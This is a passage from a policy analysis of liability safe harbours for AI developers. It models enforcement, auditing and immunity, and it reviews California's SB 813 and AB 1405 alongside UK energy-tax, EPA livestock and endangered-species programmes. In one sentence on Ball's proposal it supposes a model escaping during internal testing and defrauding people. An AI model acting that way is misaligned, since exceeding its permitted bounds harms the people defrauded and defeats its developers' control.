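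Critics see this reasoning as part of the problem. The AI news outlet Transformer headlined its February report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the labs of racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no company can slow the others, but reply that each can slow itself. They want every lab to state publicly who can stop a dangerous project, and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued. Publishing this would not require a lab to slow down, so competition is no reason to withhold it. Labs can take some steps without waiting for rivals, as Anthropic did in September when it promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.

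The models give Anthropic some support, since a lab that pauses alone may achieve little. But they show a weakness in the condition it chose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down as long as its rival does, which gives the rival a reason to slow down. Anthropic's condition, as Semafor describes it, depends on how close the rival is, not on how it behaves. A careful competitor close behind would release Anthropic from pausing just as a reckless one would, so it gains nothing by being careful. If every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would have to pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

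A safe harbour could replace this condition with a better one. Participants would have to pause when their safeguards were inadequate, but only if enough developers had joined, and the safe harbour would not protect any developer that refused to join. An outside body would have to decide whether the condition had been met, because a company that judges its own lead can decide when its promise applies.

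## What stays enforceable against participants

A firm may join an agreement for the protection and then skip the safety work. In the earlier example of five developers competing for customers, a holdout can face an exposure of 20, while joining and complying costs a developer a net 18. A developer that signs and then does nothing avoids both. If nobody checks, all five do best by signing and cheating, and the safe harbour protects them without improving safety.

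Residual enforcement means the duties, checks and penalties that still apply to participants inside the safe harbour. A participant complies if cheating would cost it at least as much, on average, as it would gain:

m(F + R) ≥ g

Suppose a firm gains 18 by breaching the agreement and loses protection worth 20 if the breach is detected. If it faces no other penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 0.9 to deter the breach. A further penalty of 40 reduces the necessary chance to 0.3.

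Losing the safe harbour is a weak deterrent by itself because it leaves a participant that cheats no worse off than if it had never joined. As long as there is some chance of escaping detection, joining and cheating is better than staying out. Changing that requires a penalty that non-participants don't face.

But a heavy penalty can keep honest firms away if auditors make mistakes. In this example, an honest participant is only 2 better off than a holdout. If a wrong finding would leave it 60 worse off, through lost protection and the further penalty, it will stay out once the chance of such a finding exceeds about 3%.

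### Finding breaches and responding to them

The chance of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the breach. If audits find only half of all breaches, auditing every participant gives a detection rate of 0.5, and the further penalty has to be at least 16. Current audits of AI companies may find fewer than half when a company hides something. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. It describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice in AI. Only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

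Audits also go out of date, because AI companies change their models so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A safe harbour could follow the same rule, with protection expiring after a major change until an auditor has reviewed the change. Automatic expiry also puts the burden of proof on the firm, which must show that it complies to renew its protection, rather than on the overseer, who would have to show non-compliance to revoke it.

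A duty to report incidents and breaches can uncover what audits miss, but a firm will report its own breach only if that costs less than keeping quiet. With a detection rate of 0.3 and a total loss of 60 if caught, keeping quiet costs 18 on average. A penalty of 10 for firms that come forward would lead them to report accidental breaches. But a firm could also breach the agreement on purpose, gain 18, report itself and pay the 10. The lower penalty should apply only if the firm also gives up what it gained.

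Giving firms time to correct a breach raises the same problem. A firm can file a missing document late without doing harm, but it can't undo the head start it got by releasing a model without three months of testing. If the first offence always goes unpunished, firms can cheat without penalty until their first audit. A correction period is better suited to paperwork and honest mistakes. Firms also need time to contest a finding, because a wrong one does so much damage.

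Expulsion removes a firm's protection, but it also releases the firm from its duties. In the five-developer example without a safe harbour, the group could carry on with one holdout but not with two, so a threat to expel two cheats at once would hardly be credible. A fine keeps the cheat bound by the agreement. It is also a more credible threat for a small breach, because an overseer whose only penalty is expulsion will hesitate to use it over a late report. An agreement can avoid both problems by starting with a published finding or a modest fine and reserving expulsion for repeated or deliberate breaches.

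The date protection ends also matters. If a cheat loses protection only from the day of discovery, it remains covered for harm its untested products have already done, and F is much smaller than it looks. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) had a version of this weakness, because its protection depended on whether a product had a certificate at the time of the injury. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups objected that a developer would keep its defence even after the certifying body had begun to withdraw the certificate.

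Some conduct should never be protected. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would deny protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, whereas the draft of SB 813 excluded only intentional misconduct. A developer that deceives its auditor may escape notice for years, but if an accident leads to a lawsuit, the victims' lawyers can look for the deception. Under Ball's exclusion, the developer would lose its protection if they found it.

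### Who pays for the inspectors

Who pays for enforcement affects whether an agreement forms. McEvoy and Stranlund added enforcement to Dawson and Segerson's model, in which a whole industry escapes a pollution tax if volunteers meet the industry's target. In their version, participants hire an independent enforcer that audits them at random and fines those that emit too much. They pay the enforcer in advance, and just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

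The table applies McEvoy and Stranlund's formulas to the earlier pollution example, in which the tax would be $4 per unit and the target averages 8 units per firm. It assumes a large industry and a $20 fine for each excess unit.

| Cost of one audit | Share of firms that join | Chance of an audit needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 60% |
| $20 | 39% | 51% |
| $80 | 62% | 32% |
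| $160 | 100% | 20% |
| More than $160 | No agreement | – |

Participation rises with the cost of audits. As in the original model, the firms that join form the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. If audits are expensive, a small group can't afford both the audits and the deep cuts in pollution, so more firms have to share the cuts. Each firm then cuts less and has less to gain by cheating, so a lower chance of an audit is enough to deter it. The total number of audits stays the same, but more firms share the cost. If the audit cost exceeds $160, even an agreement that includes every firm costs its members more than the tax.

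If the government pays for the audits, participation falls back to a third. McEvoy and Stranlund conclude that a government that wants to meet its target efficiently should never allow an agreement that it polices at its own expense, because the tax would always do better. If both enforcers are equally capable, an agreement costs exactly the same to enforce as the tax, because it has fewer firms to check but each has made deeper cuts and needs closer checking. An agreement can beat the tax only if its members pay for an enforcer that is much better than the government at detecting breaches or can impose much heavier penalties.

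However, the rise in participation depends on industry-wide protection. Firms in that model join because the agreement would otherwise collapse and they would lose their protection. When only participants are protected, an inspection fee adds to the cost of joining. In the five-developer example, joining leaves a developer only 2 better off, so a fee above 2 would make it stay out. Publicly funding inspections may then be worthwhile, even though it wasn't in the pollution model.

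The companies that ran America's nuclear reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry has paid for its own inspectors ever since. Joseph Rees (1994) describes INPO's methods in *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and rate each plant, and INPO shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The book's title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business, which gave each a reason to care about the others' safety.

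INPO's peer pressure had little effect on the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, despite years of criticism. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to replace its top management, and senior executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's power to close a plant.

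The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) offers evidence about peer enforcement but not about safe harbours, because its members remain subject to the regulator's powers. Peer enforcement was also easier there than it would be in AI. Most members sold electricity in their own territories, so they could let another company's engineers inspect a plant without losing customers to that company. AI developers would be revealing their most valuable secrets to direct competitors, so they would probably need outside inspectors.

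### Private overseers with a public licence

Ball proposes such inspectors. A legislature would create a commission of officials and appointed outsiders, which would license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to sign up with one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year and could withdraw their certification if they failed to comply.

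In return, a certified developer would not be liable in tort when other people misused its models, for instance to commit fraud. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply in full.

Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the telephone, whose maker or operator isn't liable for every misuse. The victim of a telephone fraud, for example, can't sue the telephone company. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and Ball thinks almost any misuse of a machine with human-level intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. Without a safe harbour, he expects judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI to write its first safety standards,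 in whatever order the cases arrive.

Several private bodies would compete for developers' business. Ball hopes this will keep costs down and encourage better inspection methods, including the use of AI. Competition would also give each body a reason to be lenient, which is the usual problem when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If a body negligently ignores breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection, including careful ones, so developers have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. The American programmes for children's online privacy have the same feature. He also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff may come from the AI industry, keeping recent industry employees off its board, and requiring staff to sell their financial stakes in AI developers.

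Whether collective punishment works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax body would save a developer 3 a year in compliance costs, and the protection is worth 20. The developer avoids that body only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 15%. It may well think the chance is lower, because Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct, and a commission will hesitate to strip protection from developers that did nothing wrong.

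The commission would hesitate most to revoke an overseer's licence where few firms are involved. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so one overseer might certify all of them, and revoking its licence would then end the safe harbour for the whole industry. The commission could let careful developers keep their protection for a few months while they found another overseer. That would make it easier to revoke a licence, but it would also give developers less reason to avoid a lax overseer.

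Brundage and colleagues suggest dealing with the auditors more directly, through a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. They would also standardise the terms on which companies hire auditors, to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor. Neither measure would require punishing a careful developer for its auditor's failings.

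### How much liability to remove

Immunity removes a firm's liability. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes the firm took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise. A cap leaves the firm liable but limits how much it pays. Ball notes that many American states already cap punitive damages and damages for non-economic losses, such as pain.

These forms differ in how much incentive they leave a firm to exceed the agreed standard. In an invented example, a certified product has a 2% chance of causing harm of 500, so the average harm is 10. A precaution that the standard doesn't require would cost 3 and halve the chance of harm, which reduces the average harm by 5, so it is worth taking. If the firm had no legal protection, victims would win every case.

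| Protection | Remaining exposure without the precaution | What the precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Immunity | 0 | 0 | No |
| Presumption that victims overcome in 70% of cases | 7 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Cap of 200 | 4 | 2 | No |

Immunity gives the firm the most reason to join and the least reason to take extra care. The presumption does the reverse, since it relieves the firm of only 3. It also has an advantage not shown in the table, which is that victims can overcome it more easily when the firm was careless. A cap protects careless and careful firms equally, and it protects them most in the largest disasters.

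Ball prefers full immunity for misuse but accepts weaker versions. Immunity might cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, there would be either a presumption in the developer's favour or no protection. Unlike a cap, this would leave a developer exposed to the whole cost of a catastrophe. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, which Ball admits is difficult. He also considers a presumption for all claims, but expects that some developers would then decline to join.

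The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the SB 813 draft makes the case against immunity. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. Companies using the product would have a reason not to look for its dangers, because only intentional misconduct could make them liable. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

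Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the draft, argued that immunity was also unnecessary because a company that meets a good safety standard can already use this in court to show that it took reasonable care. If the standard proves inadequate, the group saw no reason for victims to bear the losses.

Ball's narrower version avoids the worst of these cases. Nobody misused the software in the self-driving example, so his safe harbour wouldn't apply, and he also leaves self-driving cars to existing law. On compensation, he replies that the courts do a poor job. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

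Half is still better than nothing, and someone defrauded by an anonymous criminal using AI may have nobody else to sue. The vaccine programme suggests a better answer, which is to make participants pay into a compensation fund as a condition of protection. Charging each developer according to its own record of harm would also preserve some incentive to take extra care. Developers would gain less from joining, but they would still avoid legal fees and the risk of an unpredictable verdict.

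The objection about care is harder to answer. A developer with full immunity would still take the extra precaution in the example if the standard required it, so a yearly audit against a rising standard could replace some of the pressure from lawsuits. But the overseer has to learn that the precaution exists, and the developer will usually know first. So a presumption, or immunity that stops at a threshold, seems safer than full immunity wherever it is enough to make developers join.

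A weak standard that covers only some of the firms involved can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the second company can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

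Roughly, the first company leaves safety work to the second because the law now requires the second to do it. Suppose their combined efforts would have brought a product to a safety level of 7 without regulation. The regulator then requires the second company to reach at least 5. The first company cuts back, the second does just enough to comply, and the product ends at 5. Laufer and colleagues also find that a stronger standard on both companies can leave them better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

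The model concerns regulation, but the conditions of a safe harbour also set a minimum standard. If only the companies that adapt AI models had to meet them, the original developers might do less. This danger is probably greater with a safe harbour than with regulation, because a firm that meets the standard is also protected from lawsuits that might have led it to do more.

### What California enacted

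In September 2026 California adopted part of the oversight that Ball had proposed, but not the protection. SB 813 was initially close to his design. Under that version, the attorney general would license private certifying bodies for three years at a time, and a certificate would give the defence described earlier against claims for injury or property damage. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

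Business groups opposed the bill despite the generous protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" undefined and kept industry out of the certifying bodies. If firms can't tell what they must do to keep the protection, it is worth less to them.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. A victim could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. People who sue for negligence normally have to produce such evidence anyway, so the presumption probably gave developers little protection. A Senate floor analysis shows that legislators had rebuilt the bill around a state commission by January 2026. The Legislative Counsel's digests of the rebuilt versions no longer mention the presumption.

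The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, dropped all liability protection. An audit counts only as evidence in a lawsuit. The text also dropped the commission and gave its work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them that account for conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers may pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

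Assembly Bill 1405, signed the same day, regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must first register with the agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which may remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

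An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law only forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period in both directions.

Neither law gives a developer much reason to take part or to comply. Senator McNerney's office describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary, and under its text no developer has to hire an auditor to build or sell AI. Failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability by itself. In the compliance condition, F is therefore close to zero and the law adds no R, so even an auditor that caught every breach would deter little. By 2029, California will have a supply of auditors whom the state can check, which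 a later safe harbour would need.

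## What participants-only protection did in environmental programmes

California's law offers no protection, so it can't show whether protection changes what firms do. Environmental regulators have offered protection for decades, and a few of their programmes have run long enough to judge.

Judging environmental programmes requires measuring both take-up and improvement. Take-up is the share of eligible firms that join. Improvement is the difference between what participants do and what they would have done without the programme. Suppose nine of an industry's ten eligible firms join a programme, but eight already meet its standard and only the ninth cuts its pollution because of the programme, by 10 units. Take-up is 90% and the improvement is 10 units. If a stricter programme attracts only three firms but leads each to cut 10 units, take-up is 30% and the improvement is 30 units.

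Take-up and improvement can diverge because a government can attract more firms either by increasing the exposure that participants escape or by reducing the cost of compliance. Reducing the cost usually means asking less of firms, so more of them join partly because they have to improve less.

### A discount on Britain's energy tax

The Climate Change Levy, a tax on UK businesses' energy use, took effect in April 2001 and added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could avoid 80% of the tax by joining a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared these plants with plants that paid the full tax.

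The exposure was unusually certain because the tax fell due whenever a business bought energy, so the government didn't have to catch a holdout or win a case against it. A participant still paid a tax of about 3%, which left it a small incentive to save energy beyond its target.

The government negotiated 44 agreements with industry associations, each with a target for 2010 and interim targets every two years. Each plant or group of plants also had its own target. A plant that missed its target could make up the difference by buying allowances on a carbon market. It could also keep the discount without doing anything if its industry as a whole met the target. About 250 plants or groups of plants were in this position in 2004. So a programme that protected only participants still let some of them free ride on the others.

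Many eligible plants never joined. The study's sample includes 238 plants that were eligible because they appear on a European register of large polluters. About 140 of them joined and 98 paid the full tax, so take-up was about 59% (this reference's calculation). This figure is a rough guide, because the register left out eligible plants with lower emissions, hundreds of which joined.

Joining had fixed costs, such as fees to the industry association and staff or consultants to keep the energy accounts. A plant that spent £1 million a year on energy would save about £120,000 in tax, while one that spent £50,000 would save £6,000. If these costs came to £10,000, only the first would join. Consistent with this, Martin and colleagues found that large plants and heavy energy users were the most likely to take part.

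### What the full tax achieved

Plants chose whether to join, so simply comparing participants with other plants would be misleading. Participants differed in size, age and energy use. A plant that expected to use less energy anyway also had a good reason to sign, since it could meet its target without effort.

Martin and colleagues dealt with this by using the eligibility rule, which depended on whether a plant's activities came under an existing pollution law, not on how much energy it used. For example, a plant that made glass containers could join but a plant that recycled them could not, although both processes use a lot of energy. The rule gave some plants access to the discount for reasons largely unrelated to their plans for saving energy.

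The main sample covered 6,886 plants between 1999 and 2004. After the levy began, energy costs as a share of output fell by about 5.8% at plants that weren't on the pollution register, relative to those that were. The study's estimates imply that being off the register raised a plant's chance of paying the full tax by only about 32 percentage points. Dividing 5.8% by 0.32 gives an effect of about 18% for a plant that paid the full tax. The simple comparison gives an effect of 2.3%.

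| Outcome | Estimated effect of paying the full tax instead of joining | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy costs as a share of output | −18% | Yes |
| Electricity use | −23% | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −8% | No |
| Employment | +8% | No |
| Revenue | +9% | No |

The percentages are approximate because the study measures changes in logarithms. Exact conversion would make the first two about 17% and 20%.

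The method relies on the assumption that eligible and ineligible plants would have followed similar trends without the tax. Nobody can test this directly for the years after 2001, but the two groups had similar trends before then.

The tax's effect on carbon emissions is much less certain than its effect on electricity use. Martin and colleagues conclude that the full tax cut emissions by between 8.4% and 22.6%. The upper figure generously assumes that emissions fell in proportion to electricity use, although plants also burned gas and coal. The lower figure accounts for changes in all fuels, but it is based on a smaller sample of 1,079 plants and could be due to chance. The tax rate on carbon from coal was also about half the rate on carbon from gas or electricity, so some plants may have switched to coal, a dirtier fuel.

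### Targets that were too easy

If the targets had required participants to save as much energy as they would have saved under the full tax, the two groups would have changed by similar amounts. The gap between them implies that the targets were weaker than the tax they replaced. The targets may still have saved some energy, because the study measures only the difference between the two groups. If they did, the full tax must have saved even more than the table suggests.

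Other evidence suggests that the targets were easy. On average, the agreements required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected an improvement of only 4.8% without them, but other forecasts were 9.5%, or 11.5% with the effect of the tax included. More than two-thirds of the industries chose a starting year before 2000, and a few went back to 1990, so they could count savings made before the programme existed. The government also adjusted some targets afterwards, for example when a company's output fell.

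By 2002 participating industries reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, compared with a 2010 target of 2.5 million. More than half of the savings came from a collapse in steel production, although other industries also beat their targets comfortably. The share of plants and groups that met their targets rose from 88% in the first period to 99% in the third. Judged by compliance alone, the programme would have seemed a great success.

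Ekins and Etheridge (2006) took a more favourable view, arguing that the combined package had saved more carbon than a tax without discounts would have, because negotiating a target made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. This may well have happened at some plants. But as Martin and colleagues point out, the argument depends on the official savings being real, and those savings look large partly because the government's forecast of what would happen without the agreements was pessimistic.

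The discount cost the government an estimated £366 million a year, equal to 44% of what the levy raised in 2003. It was meant to protect industries from foreign competition. The study found no significant loss of jobs or revenue at plants that paid the full levy, and no evidence that the levy made plants close, although the study could have missed small effects.

The discount also went to the plants on which the tax would have had the most effect. When Martin and colleagues split the sample, the fall in energy costs relative to output came from energy-intensive industries, and the estimates for other industries were not significant. This problem may be common to safe harbours. The firms with the most exposure have the most reason to join, but the exposure would also have pushed them hardest to change. Protecting them is worthwhile only if the programme's duties change their behaviour at least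 as much as the exposure would have.

### An amnesty for livestock farms

Large livestock farms release ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, dust and other pollutants from barns and manure. Under the Clean Air Act, a farm needs a permit if it emits more than a threshold of 10 to 250 tons a year, depending on local air quality. Two other laws required farms to report large releases of ammonia and hydrogen sulphide. By the late 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recognised that it had too little data to tell which farms exceeded these thresholds. Monitoring for an enforcement case in 2003 found that two large egg farms clearly did, emitting 550 and 700 tons of particulates a year.

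The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017) describes the deal the agency offered the farms in 2005. A participant paid a small civil penalty and up to $2,500 per farm towards a two-year study of emissions, and agreed to host monitoring equipment if asked. In return, the agency promised not to sue it for civil violations of the three laws. The protection would last until the agency had used the study to develop methods for estimating emissions and the farm had used those methods to apply for any permits it needed. It would also end if the agency told participants that it couldn't develop the methods.

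The inspector general gives the penalty as $200 to $1,000, whereas EPA's *National Air Emissions Monitoring Study* gives a maximum of $100,000. The figures may differ because one company could sign for many farms. EPA could still act against an imminent and substantial danger to health, and state and local authorities could still enforce their own laws on smells and nuisance.

The agency signed 2,568 agreements covering about 13,900 farms in 42 states, which it estimated to be more than 90% of the country's largest farms. The $15 million raised for the study works out at about $1,080 per farm, so joining was cheap. Even a farm that paid $2,500 towards the study and a $1,000 penalty would gain by signing if it otherwise faced more than a 3.5% chance of losing $100,000 in an enforcement case. Turkey farmers took part in the negotiations, but so few signed that they could not fund monitoring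 of turkey farms.

No participant had to cut its emissions during the study. The improvement was supposed to come later, when farms obtained permits and installed controls.

| Step | Date expected in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ends | 2007 | Ended in early 2010 |
| Agency begins publishing final methods | 2009 | Published none |
| Farms have permits and controls, and protection ends | 2010 | Protection continued |

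### Why the amnesty lasted two decades

The study was too small for its purpose. Researchers monitored 27 sources, such as barns and lagoons, on 23 farms, and EPA hoped to extend the results to farms with different animals, buildings and climates. EPA's *Response to Public Comments on the Animal Feeding Operation Air Agreement* counts about 657 sets of comments on the agreement. When the agency then invited comments on the study's design, some people warned that there were too few sites. Researchers had chosen to collect detailed data at a few sites partly because moving equipment around would have used up the budget.

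In 2012 the agency published draft methods for eight of the 36 combinations of pollutant and source it had planned to cover. In 2013 its scientific advisers concluded that it should not apply these methods beyond the farms in the study. Work then almost stopped. The main experts had retired, and the agency moved the remaining staff to other projects and stopped paying its contractor. By 2017 it had finished none of the methods, and participants had been protected for more than six years beyond the date originally planned.

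Under the agreement, if the agency decided that it couldn't produce a method for some type of source, it had to notify participants, and their protection for that source would expire. The agency never made that decision, even for a pollutant on which its advisers had said the data were inadequate. It could leave the protection in place by neither finishing the methods nor admitting that it couldn't. The farms had no reason to hurry the agency, since the completed methods would have ended their protection and might have required them to buy expensive equipment.

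The agency agreed to the inspector general's recommendation that it plan the work properly and end the protection wherever it couldn't produce a method. It issued new drafts between 2020 and 2022 and a revised set in November 2024, and planned to finish in the winter of 2025. In October 2026, it announced that it would not complete the methods, because the data were too old and too limited (EPA, 2026). Many of the farms had closed, changed hands or modernised since the study.

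The EPA planned to notify the roughly 2,600 signatories and then terminate the agreement, according to AgriNews' *EPA brings closure to longtime air agreement uncertainty* (2026). The pork and dairy industries welcomed the decision, arguing that farms differ too much for one set of estimates to fit them all. Dairy farmers had waited 20 years to learn what the study would mean for them, so protection from lawsuits hadn't given them certainty about the rules.

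The legal director of Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, disagreed that the lack of national estimates made enforcement impossible. She noted in Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA will abandon efforts to control air pollution from factory farms* (2026) that California already uses its own livestock emissions models to enforce its air rules. The Clean Air Act's permit requirement also remains in force. But EPA told farmers they wouldn't need to worry about burdensome new regulations, so the end of the amnesty may not expose them to much legal risk.

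### What happened to the farms that stayed out

Only participants had formal protection, but the inspector general thought the agency also needed the estimation methods before it could develop an enforcement strategy for farms outside the agreement. Campaigners petitioned the agency in 2009 to regulate livestock farms as a category and in 2011 to set limits on ammonia, and it postponed evaluating both requests until the methods were ready. It also postponed guidance on whether to count a whole farm or each barn as a single source, which would affect how many farms needed permits.

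The agreement therefore gave holdouts much of what it gave participants, without making them pay for it. Holdouts could still have been sued, but the agency lacked the usual means of proving that a particular farm had exceeded the limits. Legislation and a 2019 rule removed part of their legal risk by freeing farms from reporting emissions from animal waste. Environmental groups challenged the rule, lost in a district court and appealed in 2025. Kentucky's attorney general defended the rule as a way to spare farmers "a mountain of bureaucratic paperwork" (Burris, 2026, *Kentucky joins states asking appeals court to not require reporting of livestock*).

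The inspector general found in 2017 that the agency's ability to assess and address farm emissions had not changed since 2005. More than 90% of the largest farms joined the agreement, and the programme produced data and a small amount in penalties, but no resulting reduction in pollution appears in the inspector general's report or the agency's later announcements.

### Assurances for landowners

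The Endangered Species Act restricts what landowners may do once the US government lists a species that lives on their land. This gives some owners a reason to clear the habitat before a listing. Since 1999 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has offered landowners candidate conservation agreements with assurances, in which an owner takes agreed steps to help a species that may be listed later. If the species is listed, the Service won't demand more land or tighter restrictions than the owner has already accepted. Owners who didn't sign face the ordinary rules.

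Langpap and Wu (2004), in *Voluntary Conservation of Endangered Species*, asked when a lack of such an assurance means no conservation. An invented example shows why the answer isn't obvious. Protecting habitat costs an owner $1,000 an acre. There is a 50% chance of a listing, which would require the owner to protect 80 acres, so the expected cost is $40,000. The Service asks the owner to protect 30 acres now.

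An assurance limits the owner's cost to $30,000, which makes signing worthwhile. Without one, the owner pays $30,000 now and has a 50% chance of paying for another 50 acres later, for an average total of $55,000. The owner would therefore rather wait than sign.

But the assurance doesn't necessarily increase conservation. If the owner would have left the land alone, the ordinary rules would have protected 40 acres on average, more than the 30 in the agreement. If the owner would have cleared the land before the listing, the agreement saves 30 acres. Early protection may also be worth more to a species in decline. The assurance is therefore most useful where the owner can destroy the habitat before the law applies.

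Enrolment can also help holdouts, as it did with the dunes sagebrush lizard, which lives in the oil country of Texas and New Mexico. The Service proposed to list the lizard but withdrew the proposal in 2012, partly because companies and ranchers had enrolled much of its habitat in conservation agreements. The agreements protected only participants, but without a listing, owners who hadn't enrolled escaped the restrictions too. In 2024 the Service listed the lizard as endangered after all, so enrolment had postponed the regulation without removing the danger to the species.

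### What carries over to AI developers

The most direct warning for AI is probably that targets can be set too easy. Developers know far more than a government about the safety work they already plan, just as British manufacturers knew more about their future energy use. If a safe harbour requires only what developers' published safety policies already include, they may all join and comply without doing anything new. A regulator should record each developer's practices before negotiations begin, and require at least some measures that the developer doesn't already take.

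With thousands of plants, researchers could estimate what participants would have done under the full tax, although the estimate for carbon emissions was still imprecise. With five developers, there is no useful comparison group, and a rule that arbitrarily made some of them ineligible would be hard to defend. Evaluators would have to examine what each developer changed after joining and why. That is at least feasible for five companies, whereas the EPA could never have inspected 13,900 farms closely.

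The livestock agreement is a close parallel because methods for measuring the dangers of AI systems are also immature. A government might reasonably offer developers protection while researchers develop better tests. It should then set a date on which the protection ends, whether or not the tests are ready, and require a new public decision to extend it. It should also keep enforcing existing law against developers that do not join, because if it waits for the tests before acting against anyone, they get the same protection without taking on the agreement's obligations.

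An assurance of no further demands seems poorly suited to AI. A landowner can decide today how many acres to protect, but nobody knows which precautions a model two generations from now will need. Developers have a legitimate interest in knowing what they are signing. A promise to keep the requirements fixed for a year, or for one model, would partly meet that interest without freezing safety standards while the technology changes.

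The British tax is a more encouraging example because it reached every holdout automatically, whereas the farms' exposure depended on an agency that couldn't prove its cases. An AI equivalent might be a fee on the computing power used to train large models, with a discount for participants. Developers would know exactly what staying out would cost. The discount would still have to produce more safety than the full fee would, and a fee small enough to become law might be trivial to a company competing for a very large prize.

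The finding that the full tax caused no significant loss of jobs or revenue probably doesn't transfer to AI. A slightly higher energy bill rarely determines which manufacturer survives, but a few months' delay could determine which AI developer leads the market. As explained earlier, careful AI developers also can't make up for a holdout the way firms that cut pollution can.

Having only a few firms can help an agreement in some respects. *Emission Control by Voluntary Agreements* (Kim and Moschini, 2021) presents a preliminary model in which agreements compare better with a tax when a market has little competition. A tax leads firms to produce less, and firms with few competitors already produce too little. But the benefit depends on a strong and credible threat. A few large AI developers may also be better able than thousands of farmers to weaken that threat, since a government that wants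 its country to lead in AI will hesitate to penalise any of them.

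## AI safety pledges with and without protection for signatories

Participants in the environmental programmes escaped a tax, a lawsuit or a future restriction that other firms still faced. Most AI safety pledges offer no comparable protection, so developers face the same laws whether or not they sign. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's regulator has promised to trust signatories more and to question non-signatories more closely.

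### Pledges without protection or penalties

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each made eight promises, including to test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what the models can and can't do. The companies got no legal relief for signing, and the White House announced no penalty for companies that didn't sign.

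*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company passed a test if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count.

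The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

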